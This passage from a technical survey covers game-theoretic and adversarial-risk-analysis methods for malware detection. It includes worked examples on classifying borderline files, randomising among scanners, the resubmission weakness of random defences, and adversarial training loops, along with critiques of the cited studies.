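Both iterative methods solve large sparse problems in seconds, although the newest method is not always the fastest. The number of features is therefore no longer the main obstacle. EMBER2024 uses 2,568 features, about a quarter of the number in the dense test, but its 3.2 million files are far more examples than Wei and colleagues tried.

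The remaining obstacles lie in the model. Wei and colleagues list malware detection as an application, but their real data sets cover wine quality, residential buildings and insurance, and the manipulation is simulated. They leave nonlinear detectors and other losses to future work. The formula for the attacker's response does not hold for the standard EMBER detectors, which are sets of decision trees.

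Squared loss is also a poor match for a yes-or-no decision. If the target score for malware is 1, malicious files that score 3 and −1 count as equally large errors, although the detector easily catches the first and may miss the second. Similarly, the least-squares attacker will change a file to lower its score from 0.9 to 0.72 even if the threshold is 0.5 and the file remains blocked, while a real attacker would either get below the threshold or leave the file alone. The defender's objective doesn't limit false positives, and the attacker can choose any feature vector, even one that no working program could have.

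A fast linear solver can still help a designer who has a linear detector and some idea of the attacker's costs. The designer can quickly retrain the detector for many values of γ and see how sensitive the weights are to the assumed value. The designer would then have to set the threshold for the required false positive rate and attack the detector with real files, because the solver's loss is not an evasion rate.

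Researchers who use nonlinear detectors in their models of malware detection have to give up the guarantee of an exact solution. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) cites two such systems. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) use a min-max game that alternately improves a learned attack policy and the detector, and they test it on 33.2 GB of VirusTotal files. NashAE combines several detectors and approximates a Nash equilibrium. If the approximate attacker in such a system is weak, the system underestimates the worst case, and the min-max value no longer bounds the defender's loss.

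## Attackers whose aims and costs are unknown

Equilibrium models require figures for the attacker's gain from evasion and the cost of each change, but a vendor seldom has either. One malware author may earn a little from every infected machine while another wants access to a single company, and neither discloses how much work it takes to disguise a file.

Game theorists can relax the assumption of known payoffs by giving the attacker several possible types. John Harsanyi introduced this approach in the 1960s. Each type has its own payoffs, and only the attacker knows which type is playing. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), the defender assigns a probability to each type and maximises the average payoff, but still has to know upper and lower bounds on the payoffs. Harsanyi's solution also requires a common prior, meaning that both sides agree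 on the probabilities of the types and know that they agree. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this assumption no more realistic than known payoffs.

Adversarial risk analysis does not assume a common prior, and it is used to advise only one player. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals, resources, beliefs and reasoning, and uses these to derive a probability for each possible attack. The defender then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The result need not be an equilibrium, because the attacker may see the situation differently.

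The overview separates three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty concerns how events turn out once both sides have chosen. Epistemic uncertainty covers what the attacker wants, believes and can do. Concept uncertainty concerns how the attacker reasons, for instance whether a malware author calculates a best response or repeats what worked last time.

### A rule for classifying one file

Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, applied the method to malware. The general version comes from Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*. The defender receives a file with feature vector x′ and does not know whether an attacker has altered it. The model assumes that attackers alter only malicious files and that each alteration has a predictable effect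 on the features. The defender needs:

- the shares of malicious and benign files, p(M) and p(B);
- the frequency of each feature vector in unaltered files of each class, p(x | M) and p(x | B), which the defender can estimate from clean training data;
- the loss from a missed malicious file, L<sub>miss</sub>, and from a false alarm, L<sub>false</sub>;
- a list of the original vectors x that an attacker could have turned into x′;
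- the probability q(x → x′) that an attacker who starts with x turns it into x′.

The last item, q(x → x′), is the hard one, and the defender estimates it by simulation. An attacker's best alteration depends on the gain from evading detection, the cost of the change and the attacker's estimate of the chance of detection. The defender draws a value for each of these from a probability distribution, works out which alteration the attacker would then choose, and repeats this many times. The estimate of q(x → x′) is the share of draws in which the attacker turns x into x′.

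The defender then adds up every way in which malware could have ended up as x′, including malware that had this vector from the start. With the utilities rewritten as losses, the rule is to flag the file if

L<sub>miss</sub> · p(M) · Σ<sub>x</sub> q(x → x′) p(x | M) > L<sub>false</sub> · p(B) · p(x′ | B).

If the defender knew the attacker's payoffs and beliefs exactly, every q would be 0 or 1, and the sum would include only the originals that the attacker would turn into x′.

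In the general version of the method, the attacker's gains, costs and appetite for risk are all random. Redondo and Ríos Insua fix the attacker's utilities at 0 and 1, so only the attacker's beliefs vary, and the attacker picks the version of the malware that seems least likely to be flagged. Their application therefore leaves out the uncertainty about aims and costs that is the main reason for using the method.

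Modelling the attacker's beliefs leads to a regress. The attacker's estimate of the chance of detection depends on what the defender expects the attacker to do, which depends on what the defender thinks the attacker believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information. As a shortcut, they centre the attacker's estimate on the probability that the defender would assign to the file being malicious, and model the spread around it with a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. Redondo and Ríos Insua give this distribution a variance of 0.25, which is impossible because a beta distribution's variance is always below 0.25.

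### One borderline file and two types of attacker

Suppose 1,000 files arrive, 100 malicious and 900 benign. The vector x′ occurs in 2% of benign files and 1% of unaltered malware. Another 40% of malware starts with a vector x that the detector always flags. Suppose also that 70% of attackers send their files unchanged and 30% adapt by changing x to x′ whenever their file has x. Then q(x → x′) is 0.3, and malware that already has x′ keeps it.

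The defender should expect 100 × (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 13 malicious files with the vector x′, and 18 benign ones. A file with this vector is therefore malicious with probability 13/31, or 42%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the defender should let the file through.

| Attackers who adapt | Malicious files with x′ | Benign files with x′ | Probability that the file is malicious | Decision if both errors count equally | Decision if a miss counts double |
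| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 18 | 5% | Pass | Pass |
| 10% | 5 | 18 | 22% | Pass | Pass |
| 30% | 13 | 18 | 42% | Pass | Flag |
| 50% | 21 | 18 | 54% | Flag | Flag |
| 100% | 41 | 18 | 69% | Flag | Flag |

With equal losses, the decision changes when more than 42.5% of attackers adapt. If a miss counts double, it changes at 20%.

The 30% could come from beliefs about costs. Suppose getting through is worth 10 to every attacker, and attackers think an altered file has a 60% chance of passing. Altering the file is then worth 6 to them, so they do it only if it costs less than 6. If the defender considers every cost from 0 to 20 equally likely, 30% of simulated attackers adapt. In a model with one known cost, either every attacker adapts or none does. At the average cost of 10, nobody adapts and the file looks 95% likely to be benign, while at a cost of 5, everyone adapts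 and the defender should flag it.

For a decision about a single file, only the average share of attackers who adapt matters. A defender who is sure that 30% of attackers adapt expects 13 malicious files with x′, and so does one who thinks 10% and 50% are equally likely. Both make the same decision, but the second has more to gain from finding out how many attackers adapt.

Once the defender starts flagging x′, attackers who can test their files will notice and switch to another vector. The 60% estimate then no longer holds, and the defender has to revise the beliefs behind the rule.

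### Results on malware

Redondo and Ríos Insua studied an open-source metamorphic program, which rewrites its own code to look different each time. Each of their experiments used 542 malicious and 542 benign files. Obfuscation, which disguises a program's code, reduced the accuracy of standard classifiers by about 31%. They show their corrected classifier's accuracy only in graphs, and state only that it beats the best naive Bayes classifier. They also chose the settings that did best in many trials, which tends to overstate how well a method would work on new files.

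The files were old, and there were few of them. A drop of 31% is too large to attribute to chance, but 542 benign files are too few to measure the false positive rates that matter in practice. At a rate of 0.1%, they would produce one false alarm about half the time.

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reports numerical results for a second malware test. The classifier uses 76 yes-or-no features to sort Windows files into trojans, adware, viruses and benign programs. The simulated attacker could change at most one feature.

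| Classifier and test data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No defence, unaltered files | 68% |
| No defence, attacked files | 52% |
| Defence that treats all neighbouring vectors as equally likely originals, attacked files | 52% |
| Defence that models the attacker's choice, attacked files | 66% |

Modelling the attacker recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, while a defence that assumed only a small change recovered none. But half the files were benign, so a classifier that called everything benign would score about 50%. Mistaking a trojan for adware also counts as an error, so the accuracy figures are not evasion rates. The attacks changed feature vectors, and the researchers did not build the corresponding programs.

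More importantly, Gallego and colleagues centred the defender's beliefs on the attacker's true utilities and probabilities, with a small spread around them. The gain from 52% to 66% therefore applies to a defender whose beliefs about the attacker are nearly correct. The test does not show how much of the gain would remain if those beliefs were wrong.

The sum over possible originals can also become very long. With 76 yes-or-no features, each observed vector has 77 possible originals if the attacker changes at most one feature, and about 1.36 million if the attacker changes up to four. Gallego and colleagues avoid listing them all by drawing originals at random from a model of clean files, simulating the attack on each, and keeping the originals whose attacked version is close to the observed file. They must repeat this for every file the detector classifies. For large neural networks, they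 move the simulation into training instead, but they tested that version only on images of handwritten digits.

Rios Insua and colleagues report a similar benefit for spam. Adding one innocent-looking word to each spam message lowered a naive Bayes filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, and a filter based on adversarial risk analysis reached 91.9%. Their claim that this filter also greatly reduced false positives is doubtful. They report that the ordinary filter had a false positive rate of 68% and a miss rate of 19%, but those rates would limit its accuracy to 81% on any mix of spam and legitimate mail, which is below the 88.6% they report.

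### A game with a limit on false alarms

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, start from a limit on false alarms rather than from uncertainty about the attacker. A Neyman–Pearson test detects as many attacks as possible while keeping the false positive rate at or below a chosen level α. In their game, a normal or abnormal user sends a message, and an attacker who knows the user's type can alter it before it reaches the detector. The attacker wants to hide abnormal users but incurs a penalty that grows with the difference between the original and altered message distributions. A parameter λ sets the size of this penalty.

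A passive detector doesn't know that anyone is altering the messages. If it would catch a share D of abnormal users without an attacker, their solution implies that it catches

D e<sup>−1/λ</sup> / (1 − D + D e<sup>−1/λ</sup>)

with one. A detector that would otherwise catch 90% still catches 77% when λ is 1, but only 55% when λ is 0.5 and 6% when λ is 0.2.

A proactive detector expects the disguise and accounts for it when estimating the user's type. In equilibrium, the attacker makes normal and abnormal users hard to tell apart over a middle range of messages, where the detector does equally well with either verdict. Only messages that pointed very strongly to an abnormal user before the disguise are still certain to raise an alarm.

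The proactive detector flags a message only if the probability that the user is normal is below α, so α limits the share of alarms that are false, not the false positive rate. In the two-type example, a file with the vector x′ has at least a 31% probability of being benign, even if every attacker adapts, so an α of 1% would rule out flagging it. An ordinary 1% limit on the false positive rate would also rule it out, because 2% of benign files have this vector.

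Hu and colleagues tested the game on 25,193 connection records from a 1999 network data set, using only whether a log-in succeeded. Log-ins failed in 29% of normal connections and 97% of intrusions. Against a simulated attacker, the proactive detector achieved a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than the passive one. These results are weak evidence about malware because they rest on one yes-or-no feature of old network traffic. The proactive game also lets the attacker alter messages from normal users, whereas a malware author usually can't change other people's benign files.

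The game does not solve the problem of unknown aims, because it assumes a common prior, a fixed λ and an attacker who knows everything about the detector. But it usefully treats false alarms as a constraint, which a defender can combine with adversarial risk analysis. If attackers alter only malware, the false positive rate of any rule depends only on benign files. The defender can therefore measure this rate on clean data and choose a threshold that keeps it within the limit, whatever the attackers want. Beliefs about attackers then affect which files the defender ranks as most suspicious and how much malware they expect to catch.

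### Two kinds of guess

The defender's beliefs about the attacker are guesses, and drawing thousands of simulated values from them adds no information about the attacker. As *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains, the defender must assume a mathematical form for the attacker's utility as well as probability distributions for the attacker's gains and costs. If that form leaves out something attackers care about, such as keeping a technique secret for later use, no choice of parameters can account for it.

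Supporters of the method can reply that an assumed common payoff is also a guess. A Stackelberg model with one attacker cost puts all the probability on a single number, which is easy to overlook as a guess because it looks like a constant in a formula. In the two-type example, changing it from 10 to 5 reversed the decision. Rios Insua and colleagues cite work by Ekin and colleagues (2019) in which solutions based on single estimates could be unstable, while those from adversarial risk analysis tended to be more robust.

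A single assumed cost and a distribution over possible costs are both guesses, and stating a guess openly doesn't make it accurate. A distribution helps only if it gives reasonable weight to the attackers the defender actually faces. A narrow distribution centred on the wrong cost leads to much the same mistake as a single wrong number.

A sensitivity analysis can test either kind of guess. The defender first varies the assumption over a plausible range and notes where the decision changes. In the example, it changes when 42.5% of attackers adapt. The defender then calculates how many extra errors a wrong assumption would cause. A defender who assumes 30% and passes the file makes 21 errors per 1,000 files if the true share is 50%, compared with 18 from flagging it. If every attacker adapts, passing it causes 41 errors. A defender who assumes 50% and flags the file makes 18 errors even if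 nobody adapts, when passing it would have caused only one. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, passing the file is the riskier choice when the defender cannot rule out a very high share.

For a whole detector, the evaluator can build one version for each assumed attacker and test every version against every attacker, with the same limit on false positives. The assumed attackers would differ in their cost of making changes in a Stackelberg model, and in λ in the game by Hu and colleagues. The evaluator should also vary the form of the attacker's utility and the kinds of change allowed. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) offers a way to estimate a model's risk under attacks of several strengths and types, including attacks the designer did not use to harden the model, but someone still has to specify each attack.

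Gallego and colleagues tested only the favourable case, in which the defender's beliefs centre on the true values. They have published their code, so other researchers could keep the same attacker, move the defender's beliefs away from those values, and measure how far the 66% falls.

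## Choosing detectors at random

A defender who always uses the same detector gives attackers a single set of weaknesses to look for. In the threshold example, no fixed threshold was stable when both sides chose at once, so any equilibrium had to involve random choices. Choosing a detector at random can help even if the attacker knows the exact probabilities, as long as the attacker has to commit to a file before the defender draws the detector.

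### Two scanners and one slot

Suppose a company can run only one of two scanners on each file, and malware comes in two types. The table gives the share of each type that the company catches under three policies.

| Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Against an attacker who responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always scanner A | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Always scanner B | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Either scanner, with equal probability | 55% | 55% | 55% |

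An attacker who knows the company always runs A sends type 2, and one who knows it always runs B sends type 1. If the company chooses the detector by coin toss, it catches 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of type 1 and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 55% of type 2, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. No other mix does better. If the company ran A 60% of the time, for example, the attacker would send type 2 and the detection rate would fall to 50%.

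Randomising is a way to use a limited budget, and the company would still do better to run both scanners if it could. If their misses are independent, the two scanners together catch 92% of type 1 and 86% of type 2, although their false alarms also add up.

The draw also has to stay secret until the attacker has acted. If the company tosses the coin once a month, an attacker can find out which scanner is running and send the type it misses. The detection rate is then 30% in some months and 20% in others, or 25% on average, which is worse than always running A.

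### Sending the same file again

The 55% applies to a single submission. An attacker who can resubmit the same file, with the company tossing the coin each time, has better odds. If each submission has an independent 45% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.55<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%. Five queries also carry little risk of discovery, given the 1% chance per query assumed earlier.

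*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a random classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p<sup>N</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as N grows unless p is 1. The attacker needs only the label and does not have to improve the input between attempts.

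For most scanners, 95% is somewhat too high, because a scanner normally gives a file the same verdict every time. A file can therefore pass only if at least one scanner misses it, and it passes as soon as the company draws a scanner that does. The next table gives the attacker's success rate in this case, assuming the two scanners' misses are independent and the attacker picks the better type of malware.

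| Policy | One submission | Five submissions | Unlimited submissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always scanner A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always scanner B | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| New draw for each submission | 45% | 80% | 82% |
| One draw for each file | 45% | 45% | 45% |

With unlimited submissions, redrawing is worse than using either scanner alone, because the attacker succeeds with any file that at least one scanner misses.

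The company can prevent this by fixing the draw for each file, for instance by computing it from the file's contents and a secret key. Sending the same file again then achieves nothing. But an attacker who changes one unimportant byte gets a new draw, so five such variants bring the success rate back to about 80%. Fixing the draw for each sender has a similar weakness if the attacker can open several accounts. Neither method protects a group of companies that draw separately, since an attacker who sends one file to all of them needs only one to draw a scanner that misses it.

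Lucas and colleagues tested resubmission on image classifiers, not malware detectors. One defence adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote among the resulting labels. Accuracy fell with more attempts when the defence used fresh noise for each one. It stayed constant and was higher when the defence reused the same noise for every attempt, even when the vote used 100 copies as in the original defence.

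They also compared random and fixed versions of three defences against white-box attacks. Fixing the noise made little difference to two of them. The third classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, but alternating among three patterns brought accuracy back to 88%. Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness where possible and, where they can't, should also evaluate a deterministic version.

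Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, reported a more favourable result. On intrusion and spam data, randomising both the training and the use of a random forest made it more robust. The results may differ partly because the designers randomise different things. The image defences mostly add random noise to the input of one classifier, so its weaknesses are much the same from one draw to the next. Scanners A and B have different weaknesses, so choosing between them at random can help against a single submission. The objection about repeated submissions applies to both kinds of randomness.

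### Which rules a defender should mix

The company in the example had only two detectors to choose from. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any rule at all and work out which ones belong in the mix. Their attacker chooses a behaviour v, such as the number of times to access a valuable server. The attacker earns a reward R(v) and loses c<sub>d</sub> if the defender flags that behaviour:

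U<sub>A</sub> = R(v) − c<sub>d</sub> · [v is flagged],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The defender's payoff is

U<sub>D</sub> = −U<sub>A</sub> − ((1 − p)/p) c<sub>fa</sub>F,

where p is the probability that a user is an attacker, c<sub>fa</sub> is the penalty for a false alarm and F is the share of normal users that the rule flags.

The false-alarm term makes the game nonzero-sum, but the attacker's behaviour does not affect F, so both players' best responses are the same as in a related zero-sum game. The equilibrium is therefore much easier to compute, and the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff, even against an irrational attacker.

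If there are 101 possible behaviours, there are 2<sup>101</sup> possible rules, one for each set of behaviours to flag. The defender needs only 102 of them, the thresholds that flag every behaviour whose reward reaches a certain level. This follows from how the players respond to each other:

- Each player's expected payoff depends on the defender's mix only through the probability of flagging each behaviour.
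- In equilibrium, a more rewarding behaviour must be at least as likely to be flagged. Otherwise the attacker would always prefer it to the less rewarding one.
- A mix of thresholds can produce any set of probabilities that never falls as the reward rises.

A single threshold rarely works, because the attacker would stay just below it. The defender therefore spreads the thresholds so that the attacker earns the same from each behaviour in the upper range. If the reward rises from r<sub>i−1</sub> to r<sub>i</sub>, the probability of detection has to rise by

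(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i−1</sub>)/c<sub>d</sub>,

and this is the probability of using r<sub>i</sub> as the threshold. The formula can differ at the ends of the range, where the probabilities have to add up to 1.

The attacker imitates normal users for a similar reason. If attackers used some behaviour much more often than normal users did, the defender would gain by always flagging it. If they used it much less often, the false alarms would outweigh the detections and the defender would stop flagging it, which would attract attackers again. The two effects balance when attackers use behaviour v with probability

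((1 − p)/p)(c<sub>fa</sub>/c<sub>d</sub>)P<sub>N</sub>(v),

where P<sub>N</sub>(v) is its frequency among normal users. Attackers copy only the most rewarding part of normal behaviour, since they gain little from the rest.

In one of the numerical examples, users access a server up to 100 times, and normal users average 20 accesses. Each access is worth 1 to an attacker, and one user in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. Under the formulas, the defender should use each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and flag nobody the remaining 36% of the time. An attacker who makes 23 accesses is never flagged and earns 23. One who makes 50 has a 27/120 chance of detection, so earns 50 − 27 = 23 on average.

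| Defender's strategy | Attacker's expected payoff | Normal users flagged | Defender's loss per attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed threshold, 32 accesses | 31 | 0.3% | 32.7 |
| Random thresholds | 23 | 0.45% | 25.5 |

The random strategy flags only about 2% of attackers, but it limits the attacker's payoff to 23, compared with 100 without a detector. Most of its benefit comes from making attackers restrain themselves, so its detection rate understates its value.

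Whether this result carries over to malware depends on when the detector acts. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when detected. They consider this reasonable for a malicious app that makes money in an app store before it is removed, but not for a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it. A scanner that stops malware before it runs is closer to the spam filter. The model also assumes that a detected attacker suffers a fixed penalty, which the defender gains, and that both sides know all the payoffs. If the penalty were almost zero, the attacker would make all 100 accesses.

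### Choosing among antivirus tools

MacQueen, Bombardieri and colleagues (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection*, apply randomisation to a choice among 86 antivirus tools. A company can run up to b of them on a file and picks the set s at random, with probabilities that it fixes in advance. The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses a software vulnerability v to exploit. The payoffs are

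u<sub>a</sub>(s, v) = (1 − p(s, v))r<sub>a</sub>(v) − γ<sub>a</sub>c<sub>a</sub>(v),

u<sub>d</sub>(s, v) = (1 − p(s, v))r<sub>d</sub>(v) − γ<sub>d</sub>c<sub>d</sub>(s).

Here p(s, v) is the chance that at least one tool in the set detects the attack. The attacker gains r<sub>a</sub>(v) if none does, and r<sub>d</sub>(v) is the defender's corresponding loss, written as a negative number. The attacker's cost of building the attack is c<sub>a</sub>(v), and the defender's cost from false positives is c<sub>d</sub>(s). The weights γ<sub>a</sub> and γ<sub>d</sub> convert these costs into the same units as the gains and losses.

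The defender's best probabilities come from a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can be fractions and others must be whole numbers. Let x<sub>s</sub> be the probability of running set s, and let y<sub>v</sub> be 1 for the vulnerability that the attacker chooses and 0 for all others. The program maximises U<sub>d</sub>, the defender's expected payoff, subject to

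- Σ<sub>s</sub> x<sub>s</sub> = 1, with every x<sub>s</sub> between 0 and 1,
- Σ<sub>v</sub> y<sub>v</sub> = 1, with every y<sub>v</sub> either 0 or 1,
- U<sub>d</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>s</sub> x<sub>s</sub>u<sub>d</sub>(s, v) + (1 − y<sub>v</sub>)Z for every v,
- 0 ≤ U<sub>a</sub> − Σ<sub>s</sub> x<sub>s</sub>u<sub>a</sub>(s, v) ≤ (1 − y<sub>v</sub>)Z for every v.

Z is a very large number that makes the upper limits irrelevant for vulnerabilities the attacker does not choose. The last line sets U<sub>a</sub> equal to the attacker's expected payoff from the chosen vulnerability and requires that no other vulnerability give a higher one, so the attacker's choice has to be a best response. If several choices are equally good for the attacker, the program breaks the tie in the defender's favour. A tiny change in the probabilities can usually give the attacker a reason to make that choice.

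The number of possible sets grows from 86 for one tool to about 2.2 million for up to four. With four tools, the calculation took about half an hour and needed 96 GB of memory. The company has to do this only once, and can then draw a set for each file almost instantly.

MacQueen and colleagues estimated the detection rates from VirusTotal reports on more than 30,000 malicious files, 3,515 of which they could link to known vulnerabilities. They based the gains and losses on the impact scores in the US National Vulnerability Database, which rate the damage from an exploit on a scale up to 10. They estimated the false positive rates from a separate set of benign files whose code had been disguised. About a quarter of the tools flagged more than 70% of these benign files.

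MacQueen and colleagues took the attacker's costs from the database's exploitability scores, which they read as higher for vulnerabilities that are harder to exploit. The standard scoring formula gives higher scores to easier targets, so their attacker's costs are reversed. The random strategy still came out best in a version without attacker costs.

They compared the random strategy with six alternatives. Two each ran a single fixed set, chosen for its average detection rate or its expected payoff against past attacks. Two others picked at random, with equal probability, from the ten best sets by one of these measures, and a fifth picked in the same way from all sets. The sixth and strongest alternative ran a fixed set chosen in anticipation of the attacker's best response. The table compares its payoff with that of the random strategy; values closer to zero are better.

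| Maximum number of tools | Best fixed set | Best random choice | Reduction in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3.528 | −2.341 | 34% |
| 2 | −2.601 | −2.270 | 13% |
| 3 | −2.599 | −2.269 | 13% |
| 4 | −2.591 | −2.269 | 12% |

A single tool chosen at random did better than the best fixed set of four. The random choice used six tools, one of them 62.5% of the time. Raising the limit above two tools brought almost no further benefit.

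The random strategy could not have lost this comparison, because MacQueen and colleagues scored it with the same estimated payoffs they had used to find it. The size of the gain is informative, but only if those estimates are sound. At the main setting, the defender loses 1 point for flagging half of all benign files, the same as for a 10% chance of missing an attack with the maximum impact, and few companies would accept that trade.

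Some vulnerabilities also appeared in very few files. To avoid extreme estimates, MacQueen and colleagues added two imaginary detections and two imaginary misses to every count. If a vulnerability has only one real file, its estimated detection rate therefore cannot exceed 60%, however many tools the company runs. An attacker who looks for the weakest point may choose such a vulnerability because there is little data on it, which may also partly explain why a third and fourth tool added so little.

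Finally, the model's payoffs cover only a single attack. MacQueen and colleagues justify the attacker's knowledge of the probabilities by noting that an attacker can probe the defences repeatedly. They also suggest drawing a new set of detectors when a file needs scanning. But an attacker who can probe that often can also resubmit the same file until a favourable set comes up.

### Hardware detectors and combined products

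Detectors that use a processor's built-in counters have a stronger reason to choose among alternatives. These counters record events such as failed memory look-ups while a program runs. *Hydra* (Propp and Zahedi, 2026) explains that a processor can typically count dozens of kinds of event, but only four to eight at once. One processor therefore cannot run every detector at the same time, whatever the budget.

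In the master's thesis *Salus*, Khodaei (2024) argues that no single set of events is enough to detect all types of malware, even with several strong classifiers. Salus trains a separate detector on each of several event sets and uses a Stackelberg game to decide which set to monitor. Khodaei reports that this worked well compared with other methods.

Hydra, which Khodaei's supervisor helped to develop, changes the set during a program's run. It divides the run into time slices and learns which events and which classifier to use in each. *Robust Hardware-Assisted Malware Detection*, a thesis on the same system, describes this schedule as random. In a test where 90% of the programs were benign, the best detector with a single set caught 99.5% of malware but flagged 7.9% of benign programs. Hydra cut the false positive rate by 60%, to roughly 3%. This gain comes from observing more kinds of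 behaviour and would be useful even if attackers did not respond.

The probabilities used to choose detectors can also matter. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes an earlier system, RHMD, that switches among hardware detectors. Other researchers used a Stackelberg game with several types of malware to optimise the switching. The optimised version caught more than 45% of the malware that RHMD had missed, and more than 30% of the evasive malware it had missed.

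Antivirus products also combine detectors without randomness. In a model presented at the 2008 Virus Bulletin conference, Mai, Singh and colleagues treat a product as a set of specialised detectors plus a selector that decides which of them examine each file. They find that combining detectors is worthwhile only if new ways of hiding malware cost attackers more than a certain amount. When hiding is easy and the selector is accurate, the detectors should have similar detection rates. This is probably because attackers could otherwise design their files to reach the weakest detector. Choosing detectors at random makes this harder, but it also sends some files to a detector poorly suited to them.

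### When randomising pays

Randomising helps only if the detectors miss different files. If scanner B caught 80% of type 1 and 25% of type 2, scanner A would be better against both, and every use of B would lower the detection rate. Having many products does not guarantee that they miss different files. MacQueen and colleagues cite a study of VirusTotal that found 16 closely related tools, including a group of six that gave nearly identical labels to 98% of the files. Choosing at random among those six is almost the same as always using one of them.

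Evaluators should compare the detectors' misses on altered files as well as on ordinary malware, because two detectors may miss different ordinary files but share a weakness that an attacker can exploit. In the two-scanner example, every file belongs to a type that at least one scanner usually catches. An attacker who could build a third type that both scanners miss would evade any mix of the two.

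The attacker must also be unable to keep trying until a favourable draw comes up. This depends on what happens after a detection. Suppose each submission has an independent 45% chance of passing and each detection has a chance q of ending the attack, for instance because the company blocks the sender. The attacker's overall chance of success is then

0.45/(0.45 + 0.55q).

That is 45% if every detection ends the attack, 62% if half of them do and 89% if one in ten does. Randomising therefore suits a defender who can stop an attack at the first detection, but is a poor choice for a scanner that anyone can query freely. Simple randomisation also failed to protect Magika, Google's file-type classifier, as a later section describes.

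The defender's estimates of detection rates and payoffs need to be only roughly right. Suppose the company runs A and B equally often because it believes that B catches 80% of type 2, when the true figure is 40%. The even mix then catches 35% of type 2. The company could have reached 37.5% by running B three times out of four, but 35% is still better than the 30% from always running A. The even mix becomes worse than A alone only if B catches less than 30% of type 2, in which case B is no better than A against either type.

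## Training the attacker and the detector against each other

A company choosing between two scanners can list its options and calculate the best mix, but there are far too many possible detectors, and possible versions of each malicious file, to do this when training a new detector. Researchers usually approximate the solution by playing the game out. They attack the current detector, retrain it on the altered files that got through, attack the new detector, and stop when the attacks produce nothing new.

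### The objective and the loop

Let w be the detector's parameters, z<sub>i</sub> the original version of file i, y<sub>i</sub> its true class and n the number of files. S(z<sub>i</sub>) is the set of working versions that the attacker could make of a malicious file. For a benign file, it contains only the original. The defender's problem is

min<sub>w</sub> (1/n) Σ ℓ<sub>D</sub>(w, z<sub>i</sub>′, y<sub>i</sub>),

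where each z<sub>i</sub>′ is the version in S(z<sub>i</sub>) that maximises the attacker's gain, G<sub>A</sub>(w, z).

The loss ℓ<sub>D</sub> is high when the detector misclassifies a file, and G<sub>A</sub> is high when malware passes as benign. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses z<sub>i</sub>′ in response to w. It is a defender-first Stackelberg game, and it becomes the min-max problem if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

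The loop replaces this problem with a series of easier ones:

1. Train a detector f<sub>0</sub> on the original files D.
2. Attack the current detector f<sub>i</sub> using the malicious training files, and collect the altered versions that pass in a set A<sub>i</sub>.
3. Label these versions as malware and train the next detector, f<sub>i+1</sub>, on D and all the sets A<sub>0</sub> to A<sub>i</sub>.
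4. Return to step 2, and stop when an attack adds no new files.

Suppose an attacker can disguise malware in three ways, A, B and C, and tries them in that order. The detector recognises only the disguises in its training data. The table compares a defender who keeps every altered file with one who keeps only those from the latest round.

| Detector | Keeps all files: recognises | Works against it | Keeps latest files: recognises | Works against it |
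| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | A | None | A |
| After round 1 | A | B | A | B |
| After round 2 | A, B | C | B | A |
| After round 3 | A, B, C | None | A | B |

The first defender stops the attacker after three rounds. The second goes back and forth between A and B and never sees C.

### One round, repeated rounds and equilibrium

One round of adversarial training responds only to the attack on the original detector. In the example, the retrained detector stops every file disguised with A, so a test on the old altered files would show an evasion rate of 0%. But a new attack would use B and succeed every time. An evaluator therefore has to run a new attack against the retrained detector.

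Retraining on more altered files from one round does not necessarily make a detector harder to evade. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports tests of neural networks retrained on 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples. Retraining made some networks harder to evade, but adding more samples then raised the evasion rate again, to as much as 79%.

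In repeated best response, each side reacts to the other's latest choice. The choices may never settle, even if every response is exact, and in the first section's game with high and low thresholds they cycle. If each player instead responds to the other's average past behaviour, the averages in a game that small approach the mixed equilibrium. Keeping all the old altered files has a similar steadying effect, because the detector has to handle the attacker's whole history.

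A true equilibrium must also hold against choices the loop never tried. If the attacker in the example had a fourth disguise that the evaluator's attack tool couldn't produce, the loop would still stop after three rounds, but a real attacker would get past the detector with that disguise.

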